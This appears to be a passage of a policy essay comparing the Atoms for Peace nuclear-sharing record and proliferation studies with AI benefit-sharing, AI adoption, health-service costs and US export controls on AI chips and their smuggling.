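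Sweden shows how dependence on a supplier could restrain a weapons programme. It set up its energy programme partly to make plutonium for weapons, but its reactors used American heavy water. In the early 1960s, its officials concluded that reactors running on imported American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States deliberately kept the price of this fuel low. The reactors that used it came with inspections and produced plutonium less suited to bombs. Sweden decided against building a bomb for other reasons too, but by then a weapons programme would have endangered its electricity plans.

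Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and questions whether civil nuclear cooperation gives countries a technical advantage in building weapons. He argues that it may often hold back developing countries' capacity to do so.

| Study | Period | Help or activity measured | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 1950–2000 | Civilian cooperation agreements | Starting a programme; acquiring a bomb | Both more likely, especially under threat |
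| Kroenig, main test | 1945–2000 | Help with weapons, bomb material, enrichment or reprocessing | Acquiring a bomb | Risk up 711 per cent |
| Kroenig, reactor test | 1945–2000 | Any foreign help to build a reactor | Acquiring a bomb | Less likely in every model, significantly so in some |
| Miller, main test | 1954–2000 | Power reactors working or under construction | Starting a programme | No clear effect |
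| Miller, second test | From 1954 | The same, among countries seeking weapons | Acquiring a bomb | 4 of 9 with reactors, 3 of 8 without |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Fuhrmann counts signed agreements, but a government can sign one without receiving much. Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. A country with a cooperation agreement and a few trained scientists has gained some knowledge and would lose little if the supplier left, whereas one that gets a third of its electricity from imported fuel would lose a lot. Miller offers this as a possible reason agreements and IAEA aid might raise the risk while energy programmes do not.

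His own study, however, leaves out research reactors, the typical export of the 1950s. He does this to isolate nuclear energy, and because testing whether nuclear knowledge in general helps a country get nuclear weapons would be nearly circular. The choice is reasonable, but it means the best evidence in favour of sharing concerns large power programmes, most of which came later and under stricter conditions.

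It is also hard to tell whether civilian help affected weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, as Sweden's early plans illustrate, so the help and a weapons programme may occur together even if the help made no difference. Miller and Kroenig adjusted for observable differences between countries, and Kroenig also compared recipients with the most similar countries that had received no help. Neither method can adjust for an intention that a government kept secret.

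Suppliers, too, choose whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, also published in 2009, Fuhrmann found that countries tend to give civilian nuclear help to their allies, to their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to other democracies. Help could look safer than it is when it goes to allies under American protection, which may have less need of a bomb, and more dangerous than it is when it goes to enemies' enemies, which are probably in dangerous regions. The effect of refusing help is also uncertain. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive nuclear help and got none. It never built a bomb, but nobody knows whether it would have built one with their help.

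Because weapons programmes are rare, the treatment of a single country can change a result. Miller's strongest evidence of danger is that new programmes began at a higher rate where reactors were working or under construction, but this evidence weakens considerably if Iran is left out. Iran had started building a power reactor in 1975, but work had stopped by the time it began its weapons programme during its war with Iraq. With so few programmes to study, a finding of "no clear effect" does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

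Starting a weapons programme is also different from finishing one. Training and a research reactor might tempt a government to start, whereas an enrichment plant matters most to a government that has already decided to pursue weapons. Some countries stop partway. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries had developed enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. All 21 count as countries without the bomb, though several could build one fairly quickly. Miller argues that a country without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war, and that fear of detection and sanctions is one reason these countries went no further.

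### India's CIRUS reactor

In April 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor and to pay much of the cost. The design followed that of a reactor Canada already operated at Chalk River, Ontario. It used natural uranium, so India could make fuel from its own uranium without enriching it. The United States sold India the heavy water that slows the neutrons, which is why the reactor was called CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, United States). It started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in July 1960.

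Reactors of this type are well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Operators can remove the fuel early, before too much of the heavier plutonium isotopes that complicate making a bomb builds up. CIRUS could produce roughly 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a basic device.

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and any products resulting from its use, which included the plutonium, for peaceful purposes only. It gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. Neither document defined "peaceful" or gave anyone the right to inspect, and the IAEA did not exist yet. India was also free to build a reprocessing plant, which it opened at Trombay in the mid-1960s. It could then extract plutonium without further help from a supplier.

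On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That term was less strange then, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and other engineering work. Because an explosive made for digging can also be used as a weapon, the NPT bans all nuclear explosives for members without nuclear weapons, whatever they call them. India had not joined the treaty, so the ban did not apply to it.

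The suppliers had warned India, the United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971, that they would regard a nuclear explosion as a breach of its promises. India did not accept their reading, and the promises were not worded clearly enough to settle the disagreement. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States and India had a long dispute over fuel for a power station. Neither affected the plutonium the CIRUS reactor had already produced. India kept international inspectors out of the reactor and ran it until 2010.

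India's CIRUS reactor shows how much the statistics depend on definitions. Fuhrmann uses India as one of two case studies linking peaceful nuclear help to weapons. Kroenig does not count supplying a reactor as sensitive assistance, so his main test treats India as having got the bomb without such help. Miller counts India as having an energy programme because it was also building power stations, but does not count CIRUS itself.

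### What if the United States had not shared?

None of these studies can measure the effect of Atoms for Peace as a whole. They compare countries that received more help with countries that received less, so they miss the effects the programme had on both groups. If it made inspections normal everywhere, for example, countries with no American agreement also benefited. The technical papers released at Geneva in 1955 reached those countries too.

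If the United States had refused to share civilian nuclear technology, it would probably have delayed some bombs but prevented few. The Soviet Union, Britain and Canada could also export the technology. France chose reactors that would produce plutonium without foreign supplies and tested a bomb in 1960. Without the CIRUS research reactor, India might have needed several more years to build a bomb, but it had capable scientists and domestic uranium, and by 1985 it was running a larger research reactor of its own design. Even a delay of several years is valuable, because governments and threats change in that time.

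Refusing to share civilian nuclear technology would also have made it harder to see what other countries were doing. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. Miller recounts that the CIA, in a 1983 report, found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq would depend heavily on a foreign supplier for a large reactor. The analysts had been looking for a bomb programme that used civilian nuclear power, while Iraq was pursuing enrichment.

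The programme's most important contribution may have been the institutions that grew out of it. The IAEA already had a working inspectorate when governments negotiated the NPT. American officials also saw early on that exports gave them influence. In a December 1957 report quoted by Miller, the National Security Council expected American pre-eminence in civilian technology to increase acceptance of safeguards. Kroenig found that NPT members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, although countries with no interest in the bomb presumably found it easier to join.

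The early offers of civilian technology explain only part of the restraint. American alliances gave countries such as Japan and West Germany another reason not to build a bomb, and the superpowers had their own reasons to want a treaty limiting the number of nuclear states. Much of the restraint also came from people who thought the sharing was dangerous. Miller calls their fear partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because officials who expected civilian programmes to produce bombs set up the inspections and sanctions that made this less likely.

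On balance, the evidence favors sharing technology in exchange for inspection over the freer sharing of the 1950s. Civilian nuclear power does not seem to have spread weapons much where it was inspected and suppliers were ready to act, and it may have restrained some governments. Providing research reactors and knowledge in return for a promise of peaceful use probably helped a few determined countries pursue weapons. Without that early sharing, the inspection system might have come later or been weaker, but nobody can say by how much.

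### Which findings could apply to AI

The wording problem at CIRUS could also arise with AI. A government that receives an AI model for peaceful use could adapt it for military planning and call the work defensive. It could also use the model's answers to train another model. Before the transfer, an agreement would have to define the forbidden uses, state whether it covers models trained this way, and give someone the right to check.

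Fuhrmann's finding about threatened countries could also apply to AI, because a government's reasons for wanting a dangerous capability can change after it receives the technology. The contrast between knowledge that a recipient keeps and a service that it continues to need could apply too, if the service is valuable enough.

Kroenig's result is harder to apply to AI. His category of sensitive help follows a broad scientific consensus that making fissile material is the hardest step towards a bomb. Researchers have no comparable agreement about which step matters most in turning a useful AI system into a dangerous one, so a supplier who wanted to withhold only the sensitive part would first have to identify it.

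Miller's figures depend even more on features specific to nuclear technology. Reactors are large, take years to build and need regular deliveries, so intelligence agencies can monitor them and suppliers can withhold what they need. His outcome, whether or not a state has a bomb, is also easier to define than AI misuse, which comes in many degrees. The culprit in AI misuse could be a company or a small group, neither of which appears in data about states.

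The nuclear suppliers also had time to learn from their mistakes. CIRUS ran for almost fourteen years before India's test. The stricter American law came only in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporting countries had formed in the 1970s, did not require inspection of all of a recipient's nuclear facilities until 1992, eighteen years after the test. If an AI supplier took that long to correct its terms, the models it had originally shared would no longer be in use.

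## What do recipient countries gain?

A government will accept conditions on a technology only if it expects something worthwhile in return. In his speech, Eisenhower offered isotopes for medicine and farming, and electricity for places that had too little of it. Many countries received some form of nuclear medicine and training. Far fewer got nuclear electricity, and most of those were industrial countries.

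### What nuclear assistance delivered

*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* circulated an official progress report on Atoms for Peace covering the year to June 1959. By then American firms had seventeen research reactors running abroad and sixteen more under construction, and the US government had made nineteen grants of $350,000 towards such projects. More than a thousand foreigners had taken courses under the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also helped arrange individual training for over 800.

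Research reactors continued to spread until the 1970s. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Research Reactors*, countries have built about 820 research and test reactors, of which the United States and Russia account for 428. By the mid-1990s, the United States had supplied fuel to at least 104 reactors in 41 foreign countries. Africa had only eleven research reactors operating when Nigeria converted its reactor to safer fuel, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors*.

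What a country could do with a research reactor depended on the reactor's power. Any working reactor can train students and operators, and even a small one can identify trace elements in soil or ore. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) ranks this as the most common use after training, based on an IAEA estimate. A small training reactor can't make medical isotopes quickly enough or in large enough quantities, since many of them decay within hours or days.

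Nuclear electricity reached far fewer countries. *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (PBS NewsHour, April 2026) counted just over 400 power reactors in 31 countries. The number of countries has hardly changed in recent years, according to Nuclear Engineering International, because departures from nuclear power have offset newcomers such as Belarus and the United Arab Emirates. In Africa, only South Africa has a nuclear power station, although Egypt is building one.

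Bangladesh got its first nuclear electricity on 17 November 2026, almost 73 years after the Atoms for Peace speech. Officials had begun planning a reactor at Rooppur in the early 1960s, when the country was still East Pakistan. The first unit supplied 350 of its eventual 1,200 megawatts on a trial basis, according to Xinhua's *Bangladeshi first nuclear power unit joins national grid* (2026). A Russian contractor built the unit, and NewsNext's *Bangladesh turns to nuclear power with trial run at Russia-funded plant* (2026) reports that Russia financed it.

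Finance is one reason for the long wait. A nuclear power station costs billions of dollars before it sells any electricity, so a poor country needs a lender as well as a supplier. Another reason is grid size. Engineers like to keep any single generator to about a tenth of a grid's capacity, so that the lights stay on if it stops suddenly. By that rule, a 1,200-megawatt reactor needs a 12,000-megawatt grid, which is larger than many countries have. Trained staff were also scarce, and the 1959 progress report called the shortage a possible "major impediment".

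The best terms also went to countries that were already fairly rich. The United States offered the six members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear community, construction loans, fuel on deferred payment, guarantees against fuel failure and a ten-year market for the plutonium their reactors produced. The joint programme aimed for a million kilowatts of generating capacity. Other countries could apply for deferred payment on fuel, for projects totalling at most half that capacity. India and Spain soon asked for more. Even in Europe, enthusiasm was fading by 1959 because coal was in surplus and companies had found new oil and gas.

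Some of the cheaper help suited poorer countries better. In the same period, the United States gave twelve countries a total of $1.4 million for laboratory equipment. Officials thought this programme might be especially useful to "underdeveloped" countries because each could choose the small items it needed. A plan for an Asian nuclear centre failed because the Asian governments would not contribute enough money.

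### Who pays, and the quarrel over Article IV

The IAEA now delivers much of this help itself through what it calls technical cooperation, which provides equipment, training and expert visits for projects that governments request. In 2024 this cooperation reached 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed. The IAEA reports that health and nutrition were the main focus.

IAEA members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, but they pay for technical cooperation mainly through a voluntary fund, to which each has a suggested share. The agency's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) gives a target of €96 million for that year, of which the United States' share was a quarter. Members paid €91.2 million. Of the 177 members with a share, 111 paid in full and 50 paid nothing. Extra donations and other income brought the programme's total to €135.4 million, up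 from €78.9 million in 2015.

Divided equally among the 151 recipients, that would be about €900,000 each. It could pay for a good deal of training or some hospital equipment, but it would not affect whether a country could afford a power station.

Developing countries have complained for decades that Article IV's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology has never been kept. The Non-Aligned states raised the complaint again at a 2024 meeting, according to a United Nations record. At the IAEA's board in June 2026, the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries speaking with China, objected that money for technical cooperation was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". It also complained that equipment was delayed or refused, and that visa restrictions kept experts and trainees from travelling.

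The complaint that members don't pay their share is weaker than it was. By the G-77's own figures, they paid 99.6 per cent of the 2025 target, although the programme's total new resources fell. The complaint that the target is too small is stronger, because governments can meet a small target in full and still provide little.

Countries also disagree about what the money is for. The G-77 regards technology transfer as the agency's main function under its statute and rejects "any form of conditionality" on it. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July of the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards". Iran has an interest in fewer inspections, and it paid nothing towards its €342,720 share of the fund in 2024, though sanctions may be part of the reason. But many governments that have no dispute with inspectors also believe they are owed the help.

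A country can receive technical cooperation without renouncing nuclear weapons, because the help comes with membership of the IAEA. India has never joined the NPT, yet its ambassador delivered one of the G-77's two statements in June. An AI agency that worked the same way could offer governments little in return for signing a separate safety agreement, unless it reserved some benefits for those that signed.

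### Who uses AI

People could start using AI without waiting for a treaty, but those in richer countries use it far more. In the second half of 2025, 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, against 14.1 per cent in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the figures had risen to 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), which cites a later edition of Microsoft's report.

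Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, and in percentage points it did, from 10.6 to 12.6. Proportionally, use grew by about 17 per cent in the North and 15 per cent in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed. These are estimates from a company that sells AI, and they count users without measuring how much those users benefit.

Countries do not need to build frontier models to use them heavily. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first in the world for AI use early in 2026, at 70.1 per cent, and the United States 21st, at 31.3 per cent. IT-Online reports that South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies, at 23.1 per cent. Computing capacity is much more concentrated than use. Most large AI data centres are in the United States and China, so people elsewhere mostly send their questions abroad.

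Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap in AI use widens sharply where income per person falls below $20,000, and that use is below 10 per cent in some of the poorest countries. Nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI: electricity, an internet connection and a device.

Language also affects how much people use AI. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use was low even after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access. Better models can change this. The report on early 2026 links faster growth in Asia partly to improved handling of Asian languages, with the largest gains in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. But those are large or wealthy markets, and a developer has less commercial reason to improve a model's Chichewa, which most Malawians speak.

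The gain from using AI more also varies by country. Dennis and colleagues note that AI has so far raised productivity more in software-heavy work than in manual work. A country where most people farm would therefore gain less from AI office assistants than from better advice in clinics, schools and fields.

### What a health service might cost

Suppose a country of 20 million people wants to give 20,000 nurses and community health workers an AI assistant on their phones. It could pay for hosted access or run an open-weight model on its own chips. The prices below are round assumptions, chosen to show how the costs compare.

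- Each worker asks 20 questions a day on 250 days a year, which makes 100 million questions.
- Each question takes 3,000 tokens of input, including patient details and extracts from national guidelines, and 500 tokens of answer. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word.)
- A hosted model costs $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output.
- A server with eight AI chips costs $400,000, lasts four years, answers five questions a second and draws 15 kilowatts with its cooling. Electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.
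- Running the servers takes eight engineers at $40,000 a year each, plus $200,000 a year for a building, backup power and repairs.
- On either route, each worker needs a $100 phone every three years, $3 of mobile data a month and $50 of training a year. Translation, adaptation to local medicine and testing cost $1 million a year.

The hosted bill is $550,000, made up of $300,000 for 300 billion input tokens and $250,000 for 50 billion output tokens.

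For the local version, the government has to buy enough servers for the busiest moments. If the day's 400,000 questions arrive over eight hours, the average is about 14 a second. To handle peaks of three times that rate, the service needs nine servers, plus one spare in case one fails.

| Yearly cost, in thousands of dollars | Hosted access | Open-weight model on local chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for using the model | 550 | 0 |
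| Servers, spread over four years | 0 | 1,000 |
| Electricity for the servers | 0 | 197 |
| Engineers to run them | 0 | 320 |
| Building, backup power and repairs | 0 | 200 |
| Phones and mobile data | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| Training for health workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Translation, adaptation and testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,937 | 5,104 |

The servers needed to run the free open-weight model locally cost about three times as much as the hosted model's fees, mainly because they are nearly idle at night and at weekends and do only about 6 per cent of the work they could. If schools or tax offices used the ten servers in the quiet hours, the servers' cost would match the hosted price at roughly 310 million questions a year. The local model would also be cheaper if the hosted one cost a little over three times the assumed price, as a frontier model might, provided the local model was good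 enough for the job.

Either way, most of the money goes on things other than the model. If a company waived its fees, the hosted service would cost only 14 per cent less. Phones and mobile data together are the largest item here. For schools, the devices alone would cost far more than everything else. A $100 tablet for each of four million pupils, replaced every three years, comes to $133 million a year.

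The prices leave out some obstacles. The servers need only about 150 kilowatts, but they need it without interruption, and a rural clinic may not be able to keep a phone charged. Engineers who can run the servers could often earn more abroad. Someone has to supply digital treatment guidelines and check that the assistant doesn't recommend drugs or scans the clinic doesn't have. Many languages also take at least twice as many tokens as English for the same text, which could add another $550,000 to the hosted bill in this example.

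Even so, ordinary aid budgets could cover an AI service, which was never true of a nuclear power station. An average country would get about €900,000 from the IAEA's programme, enough to pay the hosted fees in this example and leave some for training.

### Dependence and a say in design

This country would pay about $1.2 million a year more, the difference between the two totals, to avoid depending on a provider that might change its prices or cut it off. Some governments would think that money well spent, but they would still depend on foreign chips and on somebody else to train the next model.

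Wiaterek and Snoeij worry about this kind of dependence. They think the word "sharing" can hide it, and that talk of "benefits" leaves out the extraction that AI profits depend on. They also think benefit-sharing is more likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China than to reduce it. Recipients may have to side with one of the two countries when they choose a supplier.

Wiaterek and Snoeij draw on other fields in which poorer countries were promised a share. Countries that give researchers access to their genetic resources usually don't get the resulting pandemic products in return, despite several international agreements. The UN has also called for space exploration to benefit everyone, but most poorer countries have been left behind. Wiaterek and Snoeij discuss these cases only briefly, but they fit the nuclear record, in which the promise was broad and nobody had to deliver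 a particular amount.

Wiaterek and Snoeij propose bargaining power as the remedy. They suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand both frontier models and the means to develop such systems at home, perhaps on behalf of other countries as well. India may well get better terms for itself, but it is less clear why it would use that leverage to help Malawi. Wiaterek and Snoeij concede that arguments from global justice barely influence decisions now.

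Having a say in how AI systems are designed matters to recipient countries for practical reasons as well as for independence. A health ministry can reject a bad assistant, but it cannot easily make a foreign developer collect speech in a minority language or test a model on the illnesses most common in its clinics. African researchers in the Masakhane network have taken on part of this work, building datasets and translation tools for African languages with people who speak them. They need steady funding more than access to a frontier model.

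### Would the market do it anyway?

Dennis and colleagues, writing in early 2025, take seriously the objection that companies already spread AI faster than any programme would. Software is easier to distribute than physical technology, and people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama. Rising incomes also make developing countries more attractive customers. Microsoft calls AI's spread the fastest adoption of a technology in history.

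A programme that mainly handed out chatbot subscriptions would often pay for access that people were about to get anyway. Unlike a reactor, a chatbot requires only a phone and a free account. Chatbot use in the Global South rose by about two percentage points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, without any treaty to promote it.

The market does less for people who are unprofitable to serve. Half the world lacks the basics for using AI, and a better model doesn't supply them. Companies also have little reason to build for a small language or to reserve capacity for a ministry that pays late. To offer recipients something they would not get anyway, governments will have to provide mostly electricity, internet connections, training and local adaptation. Suppliers could share most of this without much security risk, but recipients could also get much of it from an ordinary development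 bank without promising anything about AI.

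## Does AI have an input that can be controlled like nuclear fuel?

A supplier can attach conditions to a technology only while recipients cannot easily get it elsewhere. Fissile material was hard to get elsewhere for a long time, but training courses and internet connections are not. O'Keefe and Belfield both expect advanced chips to be the input that suppliers can control in AI.

### Why suppliers could control fissile material

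Nobody has ever made a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but these materials are scarce because making them takes special plants, which very few countries had in the early 1950s. The plants cost a great deal and took years to build, and the first enrichment plants were so large and used so much electricity that they were hard to hide. Centrifuge plants are smaller, however, and several countries have built them in secret. Uranium and plutonium are also radioactive, so inspectors can measure them with instruments and find traces on a cloth wiped across a surface.

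An amount of fissile material can also be expressed as a number of bombs. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It calls this amount a "significant quantity" and plans its inspections around it. Some critics think the figure is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms, but it gives inspectors a common unit for the output of any plant. India's CIRUS reactor could make a little over one significant quantity a year. A large power reactor makes around thirty, all of it in the used fuel.

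A significant quantity also remains a useful threshold over time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so 8 kilograms from 1960 would still be enough for a bomb today. Better designs can use somewhat less, but no design works with a few grams.

### A narrow supply chain

Some stages of the AI chip supply chain depend on even fewer companies than there were countries in the nuclear industry. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes those machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside the processor, which comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

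*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, bases its case for controls on this concentration. Algorithms and know-how spread easily, but compute is physical and has a specialised supply chain, so governments can control it more easily. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Since then, according to *AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

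*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025) argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its holders can keep from everyone else. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them, as they did with enriched uranium and plutonium. Chips come closest in AI, but the essay raises three objections that Belfield also acknowledges: smuggling, rival chip production and more efficient algorithms.

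AI Frontiers overstates the difference between the two inputs when it contrasts copyable knowledge with scarce nuclear minerals. Fissile material, like advanced chips, is scarce because few people can make it from ordinary raw materials. Enrichment technology also leaked in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then enriched uranium for its own bombs. But the essay's three practical objections don't depend on that contrast, and the evidence on each is now much better than it was in 2025.

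### Where chips differ from uranium

There are far more AI chips to track than items of nuclear fuel. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 5.9 million in 2026. A single chip is almost harmless and gives off no radiation to help an inspector find it in a warehouse. A large data centre is easier to find because satellites can photograph its extensive power and cooling equipment.

Most chips also do work that nobody negotiating a safety agreement would want to stop. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. A data centre can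 also switch between kinds of work without any change visible from outside.

Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used remotely. A company can rent chips on another continent and train a model on them without importing anything, so controls on shipments do not cover this use.

Finally, chips lose their importance quickly. Sales of computing power are growing so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the world's stock even if no chip ever wore out, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, about once every 31 hours, or 23 times a month. The original training took more than three months.

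Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that this amount halves every eight months. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. The equivalent for plutonium would be a bomb that needed 8 kilograms this year and 1 kilogram two years later.

### How many chips get through

Any figure for AI chip smuggling is a rough estimate, because the people who know the true number don't publish it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it from both the sellers' side and the buyers' side. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

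At the export end, the researchers added up chips that had allegedly gone missing or been diverted in 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered it to allow for false allegations and then raised it a good deal more, on the assumption that investigators had found only about a quarter of the smuggling. At the Chinese end, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each. (Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips.)

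The two methods gave estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate for the total smuggled through 2025 is 660,000, with a 90 per cent chance that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about undetected smuggling, which the researchers based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

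Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By comparison, the largest known seizures of smuggled weapons-grade uranium, in the 1990s, were of about 3 kilograms each, far less than the 25 kilograms that count as a significant quantity.

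### The chips in one training run

The closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity is the number of chips needed to train a frontier model. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications). An H100 chip can in theory do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Suppose the chips achieve 30 per cent of this speed in practice and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds.

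- Each chip does 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.78 million operations, or about 4.6 × 10²¹.
- The run therefore needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.6 × 10²¹ chips, or about 108,000.

If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed, 81,000 would be enough. At 20 per cent the run would need 162,000.

Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. Its more recent data show sales growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring them to roughly 33 million in 2026.

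Grok 4 dates from 2025, and developers have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so one at the end of 2026 could well be ten times larger than Grok 4's. The table includes both sizes.

| | Run the size of Grok 4 | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | 108,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Share of estimated 2025 sales | 0.8% | 8% |
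| Share of estimated 2026 sales | 0.3% | 3% |
| Share of chips smuggled through 2025, central estimate | 16% | 164% |
| The same, across the range of estimates | 7–37% | 68–373% |

To train another Grok 4, a smuggler would need to divert chips equivalent to 108,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 1% of a year's sales. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for that training run. The smuggler could also reuse the 108,000 H100-equivalents to train four such models a year, whereas a country can't reuse the 8 kilograms of plutonium it puts into a bomb.

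The larger run, however, would need more chips than the central estimate of how many were smuggled into China in two years, and they would have to be connected at high speed. Many of the black-market sales in press reports involved a few dozen or a few hundred chips. The controls therefore seem to have made it much harder to train a current frontier model in China, but they seem to have done far less to prevent the training of one at the level of mid-2025.

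### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Megaspeed is a Singaporean data centre company founded in 2023. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000 or so. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

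The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). By then, Megaspeed had reportedly bought chips worth billions of dollars. The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, and Singapore has been looking into false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Malaysia has also opened an investigation, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported on 13 November 2026. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

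Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear fuel. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures most of them, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML sells. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material because they emit no radiation for inspectors to detect and can be used remotely through cloud services. Controlling chips also doesn't fully control the models trained on them, which can be copied and run on other hardware.

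Three days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new export controls on AI chips. BIS (2026) said they were meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Until then, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, even for an office abroad, but could generally rent them from someone else's data centre outside China.

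The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

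The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. On the assumptions above, that many would take 35 years to train Grok 4. A limit this low makes it harder to split a large job between many data centres, and the rule also adds together sites that share work over a network. But the limit also covers a lot of ordinary business computing, although the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

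The other main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The US government may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

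Most of these countries are the kind that benefit-sharing proposals are meant to help. In July 2025 CNAS recommended a special partnership with Brazil to draw it closer to the United States, and sixteen months later Brazil was on a list of smuggling risks. Because of the exemption, the easiest way for a Brazilian hospital or university to use the newest chips will probably be through an American company's data centre, which would leave it as dependent on its supplier as the countries that leased American uranium were.

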